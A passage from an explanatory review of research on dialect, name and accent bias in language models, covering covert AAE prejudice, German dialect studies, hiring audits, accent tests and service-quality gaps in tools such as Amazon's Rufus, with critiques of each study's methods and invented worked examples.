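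Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to hide their racism. A more cautious reading is that the training changed how GPT-3.5 completed sentences about Black people but had little effect on how it completed those about AAE speakers. Covert prejudice didn't measurably worsen, and the gap between it and overt prejudice grew because the overt answers improved. The feedback may also favour SAE. *Rejected Dialects* found that reward models, which stand in for human judges during this training, often score "White Mainstream English" texts higher than African American ones.

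### German dialects

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* helps test whether covert dialect bias is only a product of American racism, because German dialects have little to do with race. The researchers took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers then tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

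The researchers chose six traits to test based on surveys of Germans, who tend to think of dialect speakers as uneducated, careless, closed-minded, rural and temperamental, but also as friendly. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, the researchers put both writers in one prompt and recorded the model's written answers.

In the *association task*, the model received ten adjectives, five for a trait and five for its opposite, and assigned each one to Writer A or Writer B. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, minus 1. If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" adjectives and one "educated" one, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means every adjective followed the stereotype.

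In the *decision task*, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation. For example, it might send one writer to a careers stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers. Each stereotypical choice counted as +1 and each opposite choice as −1.

Nearly all the models followed the stereotypes in both tasks. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the association task when it saw only the texts, and 0.91 in the decision task, which means that about 95% of its choices there were stereotypical. A high score shows that a model was consistent, but not how strong its opinion was. The model had to give each adjective to one writer or the other, so even a very slight lean could produce a score of 1.0 if it always went in the same direction.

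Some of the traits are also more worrying than others. Dialect speakers in Germany are more concentrated outside the cities, so guessing that a Bavarian writer lives in the countryside may be a fair inference from limited evidence. Sending that writer to the farmworkers' stall is much harder to defend. In the profiles, most models used words such as "professor" and "researcher" more for writers of standard German, but the words that marked out dialect writers included "linguist", which is also an educated profession. This may be because writing an encyclopedia article in dialect is unusual.

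Given dialect text, the larger model in a family was more biased in 18 of the 20 significant comparisons in the association task, and in all 22 in the decision task. This makes it less likely that the trend Hofmann and colleagues found in their American study was peculiar to older models. The earlier comparison with misspelled standard German also suggests that the models were not just penalising errors.

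The researchers also replaced the texts with labels, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". In the decision task, labels and texts differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more bias in 88% of those 52. In the association task, the label produced more bias in 70% of the 44 significant comparisons.

They read this as evidence that models still discriminate openly against dialect speakers. That seems right, but the design probably contributes to the size of the effect. A Wikipedia article contains other information about its writer, such as an interest in geography. With the labels, the model has to recommend one of two people for the psychiatrists' stall, and the only information it has is that one writes in dialect and the other doesn't.

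### Rating texts separately or side by side

The German researchers always showed the two writers together, whereas Hofmann and colleagues always showed the texts separately. Kondapally and colleagues compared the two arrangements using the same pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They gave their 1-to-5 trait-rating task to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and an OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0-mini. In the *absolute* setting, the model rated one tweet at a time, and in the *contrastive* setting, it rated both tweets in a pair in one prompt. They ran each prompt five times and kept the most common score.

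They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If SAE tweets score 0.3 points higher for articulation on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, then d is 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Even in the absolute setting, all three models rated SAE tweets higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The effect size (d) was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation but below 0.2 for determination. The gaps generally grew when tweets were presented side by side. DeepSeek-V3 changed the most: its d values rose by about 52% on average and reached the "large" range for every trait except determination.

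Kondapally and colleagues also report the average absolute difference between paired scores, which ignores direction. This detects large differences that would otherwise cancel out, but it is weaker evidence of bias than they suggest. Random variation between runs also raises the average, because absolute differences can't be negative. Cohen's d is the better guide here because random differences in opposite directions tend to cancel.

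Other versions of Llama showed bias in the same direction, but comparing unlabelled tweets side by side did not consistently increase it. Naming the dialect reduced the overall bias of Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when they rated tweets separately, but increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini when they rated tweets together. The German result, in which labels increased bias, also came from side-by-side prompts. Most of the increase in bias may therefore come from combining labels with direct comparison.

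Kondapally and colleagues argue that the side-by-side results are closer to real uses such as ranking job candidates. This is only partly convincing. A recruiter's model does compare candidates, but they don't submit the same message in two dialects. When two tweets mean the same thing and the prompt asks for separate scores, dialect is nearly the only basis for scoring them differently. Real applications also differ in experience and qualifications, which could reduce the influence of dialect or just make it harder to see. Repeating the test with pairs that also differ in content would be useful.

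### Separating race from prestige

A model might rate AAE below SAE because it associates AAE with Black speakers or because AAE has low social standing. Comparing only these two varieties can't distinguish the explanations, because AAE differs from SAE in both respects.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026), Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji designed a study to separate the effects of race and prestige. They added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to a comparison of SAE and AAE. Both Nigerian varieties have mainly Black speakers, but the standard variety has more prestige. If models marked down AAE and Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige would be the likelier explanation. If they marked down all three, race would be more plausible, although the models might also be reacting to a foreign variety of English.

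Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and gave them to ten openly available models. They measured how strongly each model associated the speaker with adjectives such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "unstable". They asked about the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate to see whether the bias changed as the relationship became closer.

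The choice of housing is practical. Abdullah told Smith that companies are already proposing AI tools for rental platforms, and that housing discrimination is well documented and illegal. Including three relationships is clever because a landlord might care mostly about whether someone pays the rent, while a roommate has to live with that person. A model that was neutral about tenants but negative about roommates would show a more personal kind of prejudice.

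The study produced more than half a million scores, but that number overstates the amount of evidence. Ten models, 260 groups of sentences, four varieties and three relationships make 31,200 combinations, so most of the scores must come from scoring many adjectives for each combination. Scores for "reliable" and "trustworthy" after the same sentence will tend to be correlated. The number of sentence groups is a better indication of how much independent evidence there is.

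According to Dalhousie News, the main finding is that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Either race or prestige could explain this finding alone, but it extends the evidence for covert bias to ten models and to a setting with obvious practical stakes.

### Whether these tests predict what a model does in use

Abdullah told Smith that this bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words and not in the text it produces, so ordinary tests of outputs will miss it. This is a good reason to examine the probabilities, but if the bias never reaches the text, it isn't clear how it would harm anyone.

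A change in word probabilities can affect results even when the most likely word stays the same. Many systems choose words partly at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so a word that becomes 20% more likely will appear about 20% more often. Other systems use the probabilities directly, for example to rank applicants by how likely the model is to answer "yes".

If a system always picks the most likely word, a small shift in probability changes the decision only in close cases. Suppose reading AAE raises a screening model's probability of "reject" by four percentage points. An applicant for a flat who would have been at 48% is now at 52% and is rejected, while one who goes from 20% to 24% is still accepted. The total harm depends on how many applicants are near 50%, which matched guise probing doesn't measure.

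Kondapally and colleagues measured both Llama's written scores and its probabilities, and found that the two mostly agreed in direction. When Llama rated tweets separately, the probability it gave the lowest articulation score was about 1.6 times as high for AAE tweets as for SAE tweets, and its written articulation scores were also lower for AAE. Kondapally and colleagues list the probability result as an exception to the usual stereotype, but the stereotype would predict a higher chance of the lowest score.

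Other researchers have found differences without looking at probabilities. The accent research that Schlosser reports used the models' actual scores. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 can discriminate against speakers of nonstandard varieties of English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and found that it gave worse answers to prompts in minoritised dialects, especially when the prompts contained typos.

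These studies show that dialect affects what models produce, including in a product that people use, but not that association scores predict those effects. Rufus might give a worse answer because it misinterpreted the question, even if it has no negative associations with the customer. Researchers would need to measure associations and decisions in the same models to test whether the associations predict the decisions.

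The German study comes closest, and its results are mixed. The adjectives and the decisions agreed for five of the six traits but often disagreed for friendliness. In the association task, most of the significant results linked dialect writers with *unfriendly* adjectives, but in the decision task, the models followed the human stereotype that dialect speakers are friendly. The tasks may have measured different things. In one decision, a model chose which writer should welcome a "chatty" new colleague and which should welcome a "distant" one, and it could make that match without considering either writer friendly. Still, a tester who had seen only the adjectives would have predicted the wrong decisions about friendliness.

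Forced choices are a separate problem because they prevent a model from answering that a tweet reveals nothing about its writer. A chatbot might give that answer if someone asked whether the writer was lazy. Hofmann and colleagues ruled it out for GPT-4 by restricting the model to their adjectives. The German researchers did let models decline, but no model did so more than 17% of the time.

How realistic it is to force a model to rate a speaker depends on the product. Few people ask a chatbot to guess a stranger's IQ from a tweet, so a forced answer to that question is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. But a hiring tool may well require a "communication skills" score for every applicant, and a forced rating is a realistic test of such a tool. Testers can make it more realistic by using the tool's own instructions and scoring scale.

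## Testing decisions about people

A correspondence audit of a language model repeats Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment with the model in place of the employer, and sometimes with a voice in place of the name. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages across many employers. A model in a new conversation has no memory of earlier applications, so a tester can give it the same résumé under any number of names and see whether the answer changes for that applicant.

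The tester also has to decide what to ask for. A yes or no is closest to a real decision, but it hides any effect too small to change the answer. A score from 0 to 100 shows smaller effects, but someone has to pick a cutoff to turn it into a decision. Asking the model to choose between two applicants resembles shortlisting, but the order of the applicants can matter more than who they are. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, and the applicant in its preferred position in 92.8%. A tester who always put the woman in that position would have found a very large preference for women, so testers need to run each pair in both orders.

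### A worked hiring example

Suppose a company asks a model to score applicants for a warehouse job and interviews everyone who gets at least 80. A tester writes ten résumés of varying quality and submits each one twice, in separate conversations, once under the name Todd and once under the name Darnell. Both are men's names, so gender stays the same. The scores below are invented.

| Résumé | Score as Todd | Score as Darnell | Interview? |
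|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 90 | Both |
| 2 | 88 | 88 | Both |
| 3 | 85 | 83 | Both |
| 4 | 82 | 79 | Todd only |
| 5 | 81 | 78 | Todd only |
| 6 | 79 | 81 | Darnell only |
| 7 | 76 | 75 | Neither |
| 8 | 72 | 72 | Neither |
| 9 | 68 | 66 | Neither |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | Neither |

The *selection rate* is the share of applications that lead to an interview. It is 5/10, or 50%, for Todd and 4/10, or 40%, for Darnell, a gap of ten percentage points.

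The *score difference* is the gap between the average scores. Todd averages 78.2 and Darnell 77.2, so the difference is one point.

The *flip rate* is the share of résumés for which the name changed the decision. That happened to résumés 4, 5 and 6, so the flip rate is 30%. Darnell lost an interview in two of these flips and gained one in the third, so the selection rates differ by only ten points.

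Opposite flips cancel out in the selection rates. If résumé 7 had scored 80 as Darnell, both names would have had a selection rate of 50%, even though four in ten résumés would have had different outcomes under the two names. Some of those flips might have happened without a name change, because a model can score the same résumé differently on two occasions. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret until the tester compares it with the noise floor.

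The number of outcomes that change also depends on the cutoff. With the same scores but a cutoff of 70, eight résumés pass under either name and no outcome changes.

### Two early audits

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the first broad audits in 2023. They wrote 70 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and non-White people, and did so more strongly when the prompt stated the group than when it only gave a name.

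Haim, Salinas and Nyarko found nearly the opposite in 2024. They asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about dealing with a named person, such as how much to offer for something that person was selling. The advice was generally less favourable when the name was associated with Black people or women, and least favourable for names associated with Black women. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as an estimate of the item's value, mostly removed the gap.

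Both audits concern models that are now several generations old, but later audits have disagreed in much the same way.

### Scores for 361,000 résumés

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger hiring audit in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs by randomly combining work experience, education and skills, all drawn from real-world distributions. They gave each résumé a random name that suggested a race and gender. GPT-3.5 then scored each résumé from 0 to 100.

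Unlike in the Todd and Darnell example, each résumé appeared under only one name, so the researchers could not calculate a flip rate. But with so many résumés, the average qualifications of the groups should be almost equal, so they could attribute differences in average scores to the names.

| Group | Score compared with White men | Chance of scoring at least 80, compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
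| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

The effect of race depended on gender. A Black-sounding name raised a woman's score by about 0.16 points and lowered a man's by about 0.30. Averaged over men and women, Black applicants scored 0.074 points lower than White applicants, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. An auditor who looked only at that average could easily have missed the penalty for Black men.

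A difference of a third of a point in average score could change people's chances by more than a percentage point because GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five. The average could fall by 0.3 if about 6% of Black men lost five points and nobody else's score changed. Anyone who went from 80 to 75 would miss the cutoff.

The penalty is still small compared with the bias found among human employers. About 35% of all applicants reached 80, so a reduction of 1.4 percentage points means roughly 4% fewer Black men would pass. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers called back about a third fewer applicants with African-American-sounding names than with white-sounding names. Passing a cutoff is not the same as getting a callback, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

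An and colleagues later extended the audit to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women. It is less clear about Black men, reporting a penalty in "most" models and then describing both patterns as consistent across all five.

The researchers also estimate that such biases could affect about 150,000 Black men, 190,000 Black women and 820,000 White women in the United States, even if companies used the tools only for entry-level jobs. These figures assume that GPT-3.5's scores and a cutoff of 80 are typical of what employers use, so they are better treated as an illustration of scale than as a forecast.

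### Names and dialect in one audit

Companies and researchers also use language models to label text, for example by marking whether a message is toxic or whether its writer seems competent. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) audited 19 models on this task, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. The audit tested names and dialect in separate experiments that shared several questions.

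For the *names experiment*, Törnberg wrote 211 short introductions and inserted names that suggested the speaker was White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arab. In one introduction, the speaker gives a name and adds, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models then answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the speakers, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable.

The gap is the share of "yes" answers for a minority group minus the share for White names. For Black names, the gap was −0.060 for self-discipline (60 fewer "yes" answers per thousand) and +0.012 for aggression. Asian names made models more likely to call people intelligent (+0.043) but less likely to call them confident (−0.036).

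On hireability, by contrast, all 19 models favoured Arab names, by 0.076 on average, and Black names, by 0.031. Most models also favoured Asian names. Hispanic names had no advantage, so Törnberg's description of a systematic preference for minority applicants is a little too broad.

Most of these differences are small. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, question and minority group, and 116 were statistically significant. None of the 19 hireability gaps for Black names was significant by itself. The agreement between models makes chance a less likely explanation, but it is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because eight of the models come from OpenAI and probably share much of their training.

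The gaps were far larger in the dialect experiment, for which Törnberg took 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in SAE and converted them to AAE using a list of grammatical features.

| Question | AAE "yes" rate minus SAE "yes" rate | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
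| Intelligent | −0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

Törnberg argues that no linguistic fact justifies the penalties for professional tone and education. The argument is more persuasive for education than for professional tone, which can reasonably mean the style people use in formal workplaces. Many of the Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed preferred SAE in formal settings. Llama 4 Maverick's answers about crime are much harder to excuse. It labelled 22% of the writers of the AAE introductions as people who had been to prison, and none of the writers of the SAE ones. For drug use, the figures were 26.9% and 0.4%.

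Some features of the design probably enlarged the gaps. The models saw SAE and AAE texts together in batches of ten, and Kondapally and colleagues found that presenting texts side by side can increase dialect bias. The conversion also changed spellings, such as "-ing" to "-in'", and there was no version with ordinary typos for comparison. There were also only fifteen introductions, and repeated readings don't make that sample larger. These problems seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.77.

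The most useful finding is that a Black-sounding name slightly raised an applicant's hireability, while AAE lowered it by about ten times as much, even though the dialect introductions had the same content as some of those in the names experiment. An employer who tested a hiring tool only with names could conclude that it favours Black applicants, and then use it to reject people who write in AAE.

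### Voices instead of names

For a spoken application, the tester keeps the script fixed and changes the speaker. The University of Washington study that Schlosser described covered five English accents. Models scored the recordings as job interviews, presentations and language tests, and American and British speakers outscored Chinese and Nigerian ones. Pronunciation is relevant to a language test, but not to whether an interview answer is sensible.

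Human recruiters also favour standard accents. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes a review that combined hiring studies from six countries, with 4,576 participants. The reviewers point out that an employer may blame communication ("they're difficult to understand") when the real reason is prejudice.

The amount of accent bias a model shows in one task does not predict how much it will show in another. *VIBE* (2026) tested audio models on several open-ended tasks and measured how much their answers varied with the speaker's accent. In a collection of recordings from 24 speakers, this variation averaged 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. A hiring audit alone would have made these models look much less sensitive to accent than they were. The ranking of models from most to least biased was similar in a second collection of recordings.

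Recordings also differ in ways unrelated to accent. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, altered the loudness, content and emotion of speech and had six models judge its quality. The models consistently scored louder audio higher. If the Nigerian speakers in an accent test were recorded more quietly, their scores could fall for that reason, so a tester should equalise the volume first. Asking a model to explain its score is a poor substitute, because the models' explanations rarely mentioned the acoustic feature that had changed their judgement.

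Another approach is to change only the speaker's picture. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues asked models to rate identical recordings of native speakers paired with pictures of different people, so neither pronunciation nor recording quality could have caused differences in the ratings. The effect of the picture differed between English and Korean settings.

Comparing real interviews is more natural but gives weaker evidence of bias. *Invisible Filters* found that models scored the interview transcripts of 100 Indian job seekers below those of 100 British ones. The two groups gave different answers, so the gap could reflect what people said, how they said it or where they came from. Separating these causes requires matched transcripts that differ in only one of them.

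### Why the audits disagree about direction

Studies disagree most sharply over whether models penalise Black applicants or White men. Researchers at the University of Washington had three models rank résumés. The models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *Auditing large language models for race & gender*, where models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates.

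Part of the dispute is about which groups to compare. An and colleagues found that women and Black men, taken together, scored 0.099 points above White men, which could be read as a penalty for White men. On the same résumés, Black men alone scored 0.303 points below White men, a penalty for Black men. Törnberg compared names within each gender but mainly reported men and women together, so the advantage for Black names could conceal a disadvantage for Black men.

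The task probably best explains the University of Washington result. The three models were embedding models, which rank a résumé by how similar its text is to a job description. Developers can train a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers, but an embedding model writes no answers to correct, so associations from its original training text may affect its rankings more. The models' owners also questioned the test's relevance. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* quotes Salesforce as saying that it had released its model for research only, and Contextual AI as saying that its model was not a commercial product. Those replies limit what we can conclude from the study about products on sale, though other companies could still build on openly available models.

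The two early audits may also have produced different results because they used different tasks. Loan decisions are a familiar setting for discrimination, so developers have an obvious reason to train models to handle them carefully. Advice on how much to offer for a used bicycle is less obviously a question of fairness, so a model's associations between names and wealth could more easily affect the price it suggests.

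*Model generation* is only part of the answer. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training caused the preference for women and non-White candidates. Törnberg offers the same explanation for the hireability results, and adds that a human checker can easily spot a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" but may not notice a penalty for dialect. This explanation fits well with the results on names and dialect, and with the contrast Hofmann and colleagues found between overt and covert prejudice. But neither audit tested it directly, which would require running the same audit on one model before and after the corrective training.

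*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* also cites two résumé audits that reached different results with the same version of ChatGPT, from June 2023. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation. The difference must have come from the résumés, names or instructions.

The evidence on whether the prompt affects the results is mixed. An and colleagues got similar results when they added a real job advertisement, with or without an equal-opportunity statement, and Gaebler and colleagues' pattern also held after several changes to the experiment. But *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that the effects varied with the platform, the type of résumé and the applicant's race and gender. In applications for a human resources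 job, one Gemini setting penalised only Black men, although this result was exploratory.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* reports some effects with a Cohen's d above 2, which is very large. But d can be this large even when the groups' scores are close, if a model gives nearly the same score every time. For example, if one group averages 85 and another 83, with a standard deviation of 1, then d is 2 although the groups differ by only two points. Reporting the raw scores alongside d shows how big the difference is.

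Context can shift the results even when the applicant and the question stay the same. In An and colleagues' audit, the preference for women was stronger, and the penalty for Black men seemed smaller, for applicants in California and New York than for those in Florida, Georgia and Texas. They treat this as suggestive because the comparison covered only five states. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details about the employer could produce gaps in favour of Black and female candidates. Names also hint at class and age, which may matter more for some jobs than others.

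Name bias in language models has no single direction. Recent chatbots seem more likely to favour women than to penalise them, and the effects of race are usually small and depend on the study design. The penalty for African American English (AAE) is larger and much more consistent. For an employer, the most relevant audit is of its own tool, using its own instructions, job descriptions and cutoff.

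Employers often respond to such findings by having a person make the final decision, but this may not be enough. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI system whose recommendations had varying degrees of racial bias. People who received no recommendations showed little bias, while those who received biased ones tended to follow them.

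## Testing the quality of help different users receive

Most people ask chatbots for an answer, a draft or working code rather than a judgment about someone. A *service gap* is a difference between groups of users in how accurate, complete or useful that help is.

The basic test is to ask the same question in two dialects, each in a new conversation, and compare the replies. Suppose a tenant writes, "I moved out last month and my landlord hasn't given me my deposit back. How long does he have?" An AAE speaker might write, "I moved out last month and my landlord ain't gave me my deposit back. How long he got?" In this invented case, the law gives landlords 30 days, requires a written list of deductions, and lets tenants sue in small-claims court.

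### Accuracy, completeness, tone and refusals

A reply of only "30 days" is accurate, but the tenant doesn't learn about the list or the court. To measure completeness, the tester needs to write down the facts a good reply should contain before reading any replies, then count how many of them each reply includes. Length is a poor substitute because a long reply may be mostly padding.

Judging tone requires human readers, preferably people who speak the dialect. A reply can contain all three facts and still talk down to the tenant, and a score based on similarity to a model answer would probably not reflect this. Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers of each variety of English to rate the replies, and found more stereotyping and condescension in replies to the less prestigious varieties.

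Refusals need a separate count because they can distort the accuracy figures. The table shows invented results for 100 questions in each dialect.

| Reply | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 72 |
| Wrong | 15 | 8 |
| Refused | 5 | 20 |

Across all the questions, SAE writers got 80 correct answers and AAE writers got 72. If the tester leaves out the refusals, though, accuracy is 84% for SAE and 90% for AAE, so the model seems to serve AAE writers better. A request for clarification is also unhelpful when the test allows only one reply, although it may be the best response in a longer conversation.

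### Reasoning problems in AAE

Accuracy is easiest to measure when each question has one correct answer. This is true of all 1,216 problems in ReDial, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues presented in 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. AAE speakers rewrote the problems for the benchmark, and those who rewrote the coding problems had a background in computer science.

The problems come from seven existing tests and cover four kinds of task: writing short Python functions, solving maths word problems, working out what follows from a set of statements, and planning a job in which some steps can happen at the same time. The table shows the average percentage correct for 13 models tested in late 2024.

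| Task | Problems | SAE | AAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 314 | 63.2 | 56.3 | −6.9 |
| Maths | 300 | 76.8 | 70.6 | −6.2 |
| Logic | 362 | 62.2 | 56.4 | −5.8 |
| Planning | 240 | 30.2 | 21.2 | −9.0 |
| All | 1,216 | 59.7 | 52.9 | −6.8 |

(The paper labels the maths and logic scores the other way round, but its overall averages only work out with the labels used here.)

Some of the differences between models were large. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, mostly because its planning score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt told it to reason step by step, it scored 76.2% on the SAE planning problems and 66.2% on the AAE ones, so it could understand most of the AAE problems. The dialect may have affected whether it worked through them before answering.

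However, step-by-step reasoning does not reliably reduce the gap. The same instruction increased GPT-4's overall gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points. GPT-o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, had a gap of only 2.6 points, but this was still statistically significant.

Lin and colleagues also looked at which wording went with errors. In the logic problems, double negatives such as "He don't take no breaks" were one source of trouble. A model that cancels the two negatives will conclude that he does take breaks.

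### Amazon's shopping assistant

A product such as Amazon's Rufus adds a search system and its own instructions to a language model, so a benchmark score for the model alone may not predict how well the product works. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke tested Rufus through the Amazon app, as a customer would.

The researchers wanted questions that shoppers might ask, so they used ones that Amazon had suggested or had reported customers asking, such as whether a coffee maker was easy to clean. They avoided the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, partly because the AAE tweet contained more swear words than its SAE version in more than 10% of the pairs.

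A rule-based program converted the questions into AAE and into Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers then made three less formal versions of each question, first putting it in lower case, then removing the punctuation, and finally adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, or 30 for each combination of dialect and formality. The researchers entered every prompt by hand and cleared the chat history each time.

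They scored each reply for two kinds of failure. A reply was *unsure* if Rufus asked for clarification or said that it lacked the information. It was *incorrect* if it contained a false statement or didn't answer the question. For example, when a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", Rufus described the TVs' "vintage aesthetic".

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to SAE. It also gave significantly more unsure replies to Indian and Singaporean English, but not to AAE. Counting the two kinds of reply separately shows that AAE writers got more wrong answers without a clear increase in replies that would have warned them of a problem, which a single score for bad replies would have hidden.

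Many of the errors involved the omission of "is", a feature of AAE and Singaporean English. When a question about a particular product included the verb ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108. When the question left it out ("This jacket machine washable?"), it failed 25 times out of 36, typically by searching for other jackets. The second group is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

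One possible reason is that "jacket machine washable" looks like something a shopper would type into a search box. If so, Amazon could probably fix much of the problem by training Rufus on questions that leave out "is". This wouldn't fix everything, since questions in Indian English also got more incorrect replies, and Indian English usually keeps the verb.

The conversion program limits what the audit can show about real customers. It left many Chicano English questions identical to the SAE ones, and it changed some Appalachian questions so heavily that the researchers had to generate them again. Rufus was also in beta at the time, so its current error rates may be different.

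Harvey and colleagues also built an inexpensive copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from the real product. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether it expressed uncertainty. But the copy had no product catalogue, so the researchers couldn't check its answers about products and couldn't have used it to discover that Rufus was searching for the wrong jackets.

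### Tracing the gap through a model's development

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang looked for differences between AAE and SAE at each stage from splitting up the text to answering a question.

| Stage | Measure | Result | Tested as a cause of lower accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Tokens per word | 0.07 more for AAE | Yes, with no consistent effect |
| Pre-training | Prediction loss | 0.56 higher for AAE | No |
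| Pre-training | Similarity of training updates | 0.35 for AAE–SAE pairs, 0.57 for unrelated SAE problems | No |
| Post-training | Reward for the same answer | Small gaps that change direction between tasks | No |
| Use | Accuracy on reasoning problems | 1.5 to 5.7 points lower for AAE | This is the gap to be explained |

The texts come in matched pairs, so each row is reasonable evidence that wording affects that measure. It is much harder to show that a gap at one stage causes a gap at a later one, and Yang tested this only for tokenization.

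*Tokenization* splits text into the units a model processes, called tokens. "Building" might be one token and "buildin'" three. Yang found that AAE tweets needed slightly more tokens per word than their SAE versions. A longer sequence takes more computation to process and could conceivably be harder to understand. However, Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than SAE, and Rufus still gave worse help to people who wrote in those dialects.

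Yang then made nine models read all the problems one character at a time. If the usual way of splitting words into tokens caused the accuracy gap, this should have closed it. Instead, the gap grew in five models and shrank in four. This is good evidence that splitting words at the time of use isn't the main cause. Tokenization could still have contributed to the gap during training, when the models learned from ordinary tokens.

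In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. A loss 0.56 higher in AAE than in SAE means the models typically gave the correct next token a little over half as much probability in AAE. Yang measured this in nine models that had finished pre-training, so the result cannot show when the difference arose.

The other pre-training measure compares *gradients*, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's internal numbers. The AAE and SAE versions of the same problem produced less similar adjustments (0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same direction) than unrelated SAE problems did (0.57). Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text.

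This conclusion seems too strong. The unrelated problems came from the same benchmark, so they probably shared a format and a textbook style, and gradients are evidently very sensitive to style. Writing the SAE problems in alternating capitals, with the same words, reduced the similarity to 0.29, which is lower than for AAE.

*Post-training* is the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. It often uses a reward model, which scores the model's answers. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer after the SAE and AAE versions of each problem. Eight gave significantly different scores for the two versions. On average, scores were higher with SAE for coding problems and with AAE for logic and planning problems, but all the effects were small.

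Even a consistent gap in reward scores might do no harm, because training typically compares several answers to the same question. If a reward model scores every answer to an AAE question 0.4 points lower, the ranking of those answers doesn't change. A more informative test would check whether reward models are worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the question is in AAE.

To test *use*, Yang gave a revised version of Lin and colleagues' benchmark to eight newer models. All of them scored lower on AAE than on SAE, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% on SAE and 88.0% on AAE with step-by-step reasoning, and 63.3% and 59.6% without it. The revisions make it hard to say how much the gap has shrunk since 2024, but it has not disappeared.

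In a related comparison, AAE reduced accuracy by about 3.1 points, while typos, odd capitals and even translation into another language reduced it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Unfamiliar-looking text alone therefore does not explain the larger loss with AAE. Yang concludes that the bias accumulates over the whole process, but the experiments show only that differences exist at each stage. Testing for accumulation would require training models that differ in one step at a time, which Yang did not do.

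### Wording that is more common among women

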